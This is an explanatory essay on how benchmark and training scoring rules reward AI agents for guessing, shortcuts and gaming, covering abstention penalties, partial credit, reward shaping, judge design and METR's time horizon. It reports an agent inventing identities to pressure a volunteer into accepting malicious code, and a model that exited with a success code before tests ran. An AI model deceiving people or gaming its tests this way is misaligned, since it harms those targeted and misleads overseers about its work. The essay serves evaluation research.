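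An incident at AISI shows why counting harmful actions wouldn't be enough. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security test in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. A plain count gives each of these actions the same weight as one with no real prospect of hurting anyone.

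The severity also depends on whether the tester scores the attempt or its result. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so a score based on actual losses would be zero. That score would be right for compensating victims, but a poor guide to what the agent might do next time, when the person checking the code may be less careful.

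## How scoring rules reward guessing, shortcuts and easy points

Companies choose which version of a model to release partly by its test scores, and they often train it on similar scores. If a scoring rule gives harmful and harmless failures the same score, training on that score won't teach the next agent to prefer the harmless ones. The simplest case is a question the model can't answer.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

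Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem persists partly because of how benchmarks mark answers. Under pass/fail marking, a guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

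Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score of an answer is then

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t) = (c − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, and one that is 80% sure can expect to lose a point. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2.

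Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from leading leaderboards, including SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade conversations from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so guessing probably scores higher than admitting uncertainty there too.

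Scoring rules can have a large effect on rankings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; revised version published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its additional answers were right only about 9% of the time, so most users would probably have been better off without them.

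Changing the benchmarks might not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which learn from human ratings which answers to reward in training. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward by sounding sure. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, objected in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance on even 30% of their questions. That may be true of casual users, and it gives companies a reason to keep their models guessing, but it doesn't make the guesses more useful.

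### Telling the model what a mistake costs

The *Nature* version proposes "open rubrics", which state the marking rule in the question itself. To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues used a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if its two answers disagree. Each cell of the table gives a model's average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
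|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy, in the first column, would reject the check for all four models. With a penalty of 1, the check helps every model, whether or not the model is told about the penalty, so most of the change in incentive comes from the penalty rather than from announcing it. Announcing it does help models that lack the check, and Grok 4's score rises from 0.02 to 0.22. When the question stated that there was no penalty, the researchers used a different check, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains, and scores were slightly higher with it.

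The models were overconfident even when they knew the rule. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Anthropic has used a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets the break-even confidence at 50% for every question. That threshold is too low for a question about an elevator's weight limit and probably too high for one about the meaning of an obscure acronym. Open rubrics avoid setting a single threshold, but Kalai and colleagues admit that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

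### Agents that can stop or ask

An agent's equivalent of "I don't know" is to stop and report that it can't do the job. On SWE-bench, a coding agent that does this scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken change. The broken change is worse for the people who maintain the code, because someone has to review it.

The repair-time calculation in the consulting and code section can be used to set t for agents. In its example, a good attempt at an 80-minute job saved 70 minutes and a useless one wasted 10, while an agent that stops at once wastes no time. Submitting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10/80, or 12.5%, which corresponds to a penalty of one seventh of a point. But if nobody checks the work and a mistake takes ten hours to fix, the agent should submit only if its chance of success is above 600/680, or 88%, which corresponds to a penalty of 7.5 points.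 A single penalty for all agent tasks would be badly wrong for many of them.

A similar rule applies to asking for help. If a question takes someone five minutes to answer, it is worth asking when the answer raises the chance of saving those 80 minutes by more than about 6 percentage points. Most benchmarks have nobody to answer, so an agent that asks fails.

RegretBench and Ask2Decide give the agent someone to ask, but they reward asking rather than giving up. In RegretBench, a wrong answer scores zero and failing to answer is penalized, so guessing is better than not answering. Anthropic's capture-the-flag task with no legitimate solution comes closer to what is needed, because an agent does well on it only by stopping. Mixing several such tasks with solvable ones would be more informative, because an agent that always stops would do well on unsolvable tasks alone.

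### How partial credit rewards unfinished work

Partial credit has the opposite fault, because an agent can score well by collecting easy points and skipping the difficult part. Suppose an agent moving a company's records to a new system has completed four of five equally weighted steps. The last step succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ruins three of the earlier steps.

| | Expected partial credit | Success rate |
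|---|---|---|
| Stop after step four | 0.80 | 0% |
| Attempt step five | 0.68 | 60% |

An agent trained on partial credit would learn to stop before the job is finished, while one trained on the success rate would learn to continue. A company may prefer the agent that stops if it can finish the move by hand, but not if it needs the whole move done tonight.

The problem is worse when an agent can earn the same points repeatedly. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

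In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to give credit for progress without causing this. Let Φ(s) be a number that measures how promising a situation s is, such as the share of steps completed. Each time the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the value today of one point received a step later. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

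γ^T × Φ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation)

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero once the attempt is over, only the starting term remains, and the agent can't affect it. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus based on single moves can guarantee this in every environment.

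Under this rule with γ = 1, the agent in the records example gains 0.2 for each completed step but loses the accumulated 0.8 if it stops after step four, so its bonuses total zero. Similarly, a cyclist who rides in a circle loses the bonus gained on the way out when riding back. Ordinary partial credit lets the agent keep its points when the attempt ends, which is why partial credit can change which behaviour is best.

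Many training methods for language-model agents, however, use only one total score per attempt. With γ = 1, these bonuses would add the same constant to the score of every attempt at a task, so the agent would learn nothing from them. They help only if the training method scores individual steps.

### Training on pass/fail and on graded rewards

One such whole-attempt method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The adjustment for an attempt is proportional to

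(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model passes a task 1% of the time and trains on groups of eight attempts, all eight fail in 92% of groups. Pass/fail marking gives those eight attempts the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. Partial credit can still score an attempt that met four requirements higher than one that met three, so learning can start sooner.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a problem, however, because scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 produce exactly the same adjustments as scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85. Training then pushes the model as hard towards meeting one extra minor requirement as towards a full pass. Developers who train on checklists this way should probably leave out the division, or switch to the success rate once the model passes often enough.

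An experiment at Meta gives some support to graded rewards. In 2025 Yuxiang Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model to repair software, rewarding it according to how closely its change matched a human programmer's. They trained another version that earned a reward only for an exact match. The graded version repaired about 35% of the test problems and the all-or-nothing version about 29%. The all-or-nothing reward also rose more slowly and was still close to zero when training ended. This comparison favours graded rewards more than most would, because the all-or-nothing version earned nothing for the many good repairs that differ from the human one. A pass mark based on automated tests would have accepted some of them. The model also wrote each repair in one go instead of working as an agent.

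Neither pass/fail rewards nor partial credit prevents reward hacking. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that trained on programming tasks with automated tests and learned to end the program with a success code before the tests had run. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with fixed rules instead of a learned judge because it found that models might exploit the judge. How easily an agent can fool the grader probably matters more than whether the grader gives partial credit.

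### What a yes-or-no judge fails to record

The number of possible marks affects what a developer can notice. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) studies judges that decide whether a response meets each of several criteria. Cole assumes that the judge has an underlying score for each criterion and reports only whether it is above a cutoff. Scores can then move towards or away from the cutoff without changing any verdict.

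Suppose the cutoff is 7 and three responses have underlying scores of 5, 6 and 8. If training halves each score's distance from the cutoff, the scores become 6, 6.5 and 7.5. The verdicts are still fail, fail and pass, although the best response has become worse and the other two have moved closer to passing. If scores between 5.5 and 7 received a middle grade, the first response would move from a fail to a middle grade, and the developer would see that something had changed.

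Cole proves that, if the underlying scores follow a normal distribution, a single middle grade rules out every hidden stretch or squeeze of this kind. To check this on more realistic data, Cole used a judge with seven criteria to score answers to mathematics and science problems, and stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the pass/fail verdicts. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. The test used exact knowledge of how the scores should look before and after stretching, so a developer monitoring a real training run would do worse.

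A middle grade doesn't help if a model learns to impress the judge on every criterion at once, as it might through flattery or a confident style. Cole constructed an example in which two models had identical grades on all seven criteria, down to every combination of grades, but their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Only evidence from outside the judge, such as the correct answers, can reveal the problem.

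These changes are possible, but Cole's searches found no case in which ordinary training had produced a perfectly hidden one. The model of the judge also failed on HealthBench, a medical test. Cole trained a small model on the judge's scores but did not compare training on two grades with training on three. The study therefore gives good reason to record the middle grade, which takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't show that rewarding that grade produces a better model.

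### Regret as a training reward

Developers can also train an agent to minimise regret. On a fixed set of tasks, this has the same best policy as maximising the value the agent obtains, because the agent can't affect the reference value. Raw regret ranks agents the same way as mean value for the same reason. In GRPO, the two objectives also produce identical updates, because every attempt in a group faces the same task and subtracting the reference value lowers each score and the group mean by the same amount. A badly estimated reference value would therefore not affect GRPO training, though it would make published regret figures misleading.

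Regret is more helpful when a training method judges each step. Let Φ(s) in the 1999 result be the value an optimal policy would obtain from situation s onwards. The reward for a step plus the bonus is then

reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On average this is minus the regret of that step, where regret is how much the agent lost by not choosing the best action. The agent learns immediately which step was the mistake, instead of finding out after 26 weeks of stock orders that the total cost was too high. Because the result holds for any Φ, an approximate oracle like STOCKTAKE's would still leave the best policy unchanged.

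Subtracting the reference value also matters when a program chooses the training tasks. A program that looks for tasks on which the agent scores badly will produce impossible ones. In 2020, Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues had a program look for mazes with high regret instead, measured against a second agent. An impossible maze has no regret because both agents fail, and an easy one has little. The program therefore looks for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet.

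Normalising regret changes how much each task counts. This doesn't matter for an agent that can learn the best behaviour for each task separately, but an agent whose habits carry over between tasks has to compromise, and the denominator determines which tasks it prioritises. For example, a purchasing agent trained on regret as a percentage of the best price would be more careful with cheap items than one trained on regret in dollars. Small denominators are again a danger, because they would give the most weight to the tasks with the least to gain.

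A cap can change the best behaviour even on a single task. In the purchasing example, a $50 cap cut the mean regret of agent C, which once paid $1,000 for a $100 item, from $90 to $5. An agent trained on capped regret would choose a shop with those prices over one that always charges $119, although the second is much cheaper on average. Setting negative regret to zero, as CalBench does, has a milder effect, which is to remove the reward for beating the reference. Developers sometimes need caps to stop a few extreme results from dominating a training update, but a cap set above any loss that matters to the customer would be safer.

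### Passes that depend on a leaked answer

An agent that searches the web or reads files during a test may come across the answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured the effect by planting answers in the material that three small open-weight models could look up. The models tried 135 questions with the ordinary material, with a planted correct answer and with a planted wrong one. Their success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. Part of this difference may come from the wrong answers misleading the models rather than the correct answers helping them.

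The leak also hid a difference between two Qwen models. The larger model led the smaller by 5 points with the ordinary material but trailed by 0.6 points, effectively a tie, when correct answers were planted. A weaker model that is good at finding leaked answers could therefore score as well as a better one.

Luo and Peng then split each answer between two documents. Success still tracked the correct answer, by 11.8 and 14.6 points for the two models tested. But a detector that looked for a single revealing document did worse than chance. The study doesn't measure how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary tests.

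### Can a developer game METR's time horizon?

Of the 170 tasks in METR's original set, only 14 took people between one and four hours, and the leading models' horizons were in that range for much of 2025. A public paper describes the kinds of task, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. Critics argued that a developer could buy training material on the same topics and lengthen its model's horizon considerably by passing one or two more tasks. Failing a few tasks can also shorten a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but its horizon was just under an hour because it failed all of the roughly six tasks that took two to four hours.

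In March 2026, METR checked whether models did better on tasks that developers could have seen. It recalculated the time horizons without the 34 of the 228 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of its problems where Opus 4.5 never had, and on three others the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is also strong on other problems that involve optimising a program. METR is probably right, but a developer could get the same result without cheating by training heavily on optimisation problems in general, and the scores would then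 not be good evidence that the model had improved as much at other work.

Thomas Kwa, answering critics for METR (2026), defends the long-run growth rate more than any single model's horizon. Kwa thinks it matters little whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The Opus 4.6 figures support this defence, because the drop is about three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the current rate, while the whole trend covers many doublings. The defence is weaker if developers train on METR-like tasks more intensively every year, because the measured growth rate would then be too high. Kwa concedes that it is hard to design automatically graded tasks more realistic than those AI companies already train on.

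The easiest tasks create a stranger incentive, because doing better on them can lower an agent's 50% time horizon. Opus 4.6 passes 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that these tasks add almost no information about it. They still affect its horizon a good deal. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. This happened because the fitted curve became steeper once there were no failures on easy tasks to fit.

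A developer could thus lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon by letting it fail a few trivial tasks. There is no sign that anyone has done this, and it would be easy to prevent. If the formula gives all models the same slope, an extra pass can only lengthen the horizon. METR tried this version, and it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative.

METR's choice of tasks can change the results as much as gaming could. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets share most of their tasks.

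### Agents that stop at the threshold

A pass mark doesn't reward an agent for doing better than the mark. Agent A in the purchasing example usually pays $119 when the limit is $120, as one would expect if it had been trained on that limit. If results vary from run to run, the agent should aim slightly past the mark. With a standard deviation of 2 points, an agent that aims exactly at the mark passes half the time, while one that aims 4 points above it passes 98% of the time and gains almost nothing by aiming higher still.

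If a user asks an agent to reach a certain score, the agent can reasonably stop there, but the grader has to use the same threshold. Metavert's online reference article *METR Benchmarking* says that in January 2026 researchers documented agents that lost marks after working to a stated score threshold, even though they had followed the instructions. Metavert doesn't name the researchers or the tasks, and METR's announcement of its revised task set that month doesn't describe such a case. In that revision, METR changed 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to reward-hack.

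A pass/fail score can mislead when the grader's threshold differs from the one in the instructions. Suppose the instructions require a program that scores at least 90, but the grader passes only scores above 92. One agent reaches 90 and stops, as instructed. Another ignores the target and continues to 93. The first agent's success rate is 0% and the second's is 100%, whereas a graded scale would put them three points apart.

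Training agents on those scores would teach them to keep going after they have met the user's condition for stopping. That habit is harmless in a speed contest but much riskier in an agent allowed to spend money. Designers can catch the error before publishing a test by submitting a solution that scores exactly what the instructions ask for and checking that it passes.
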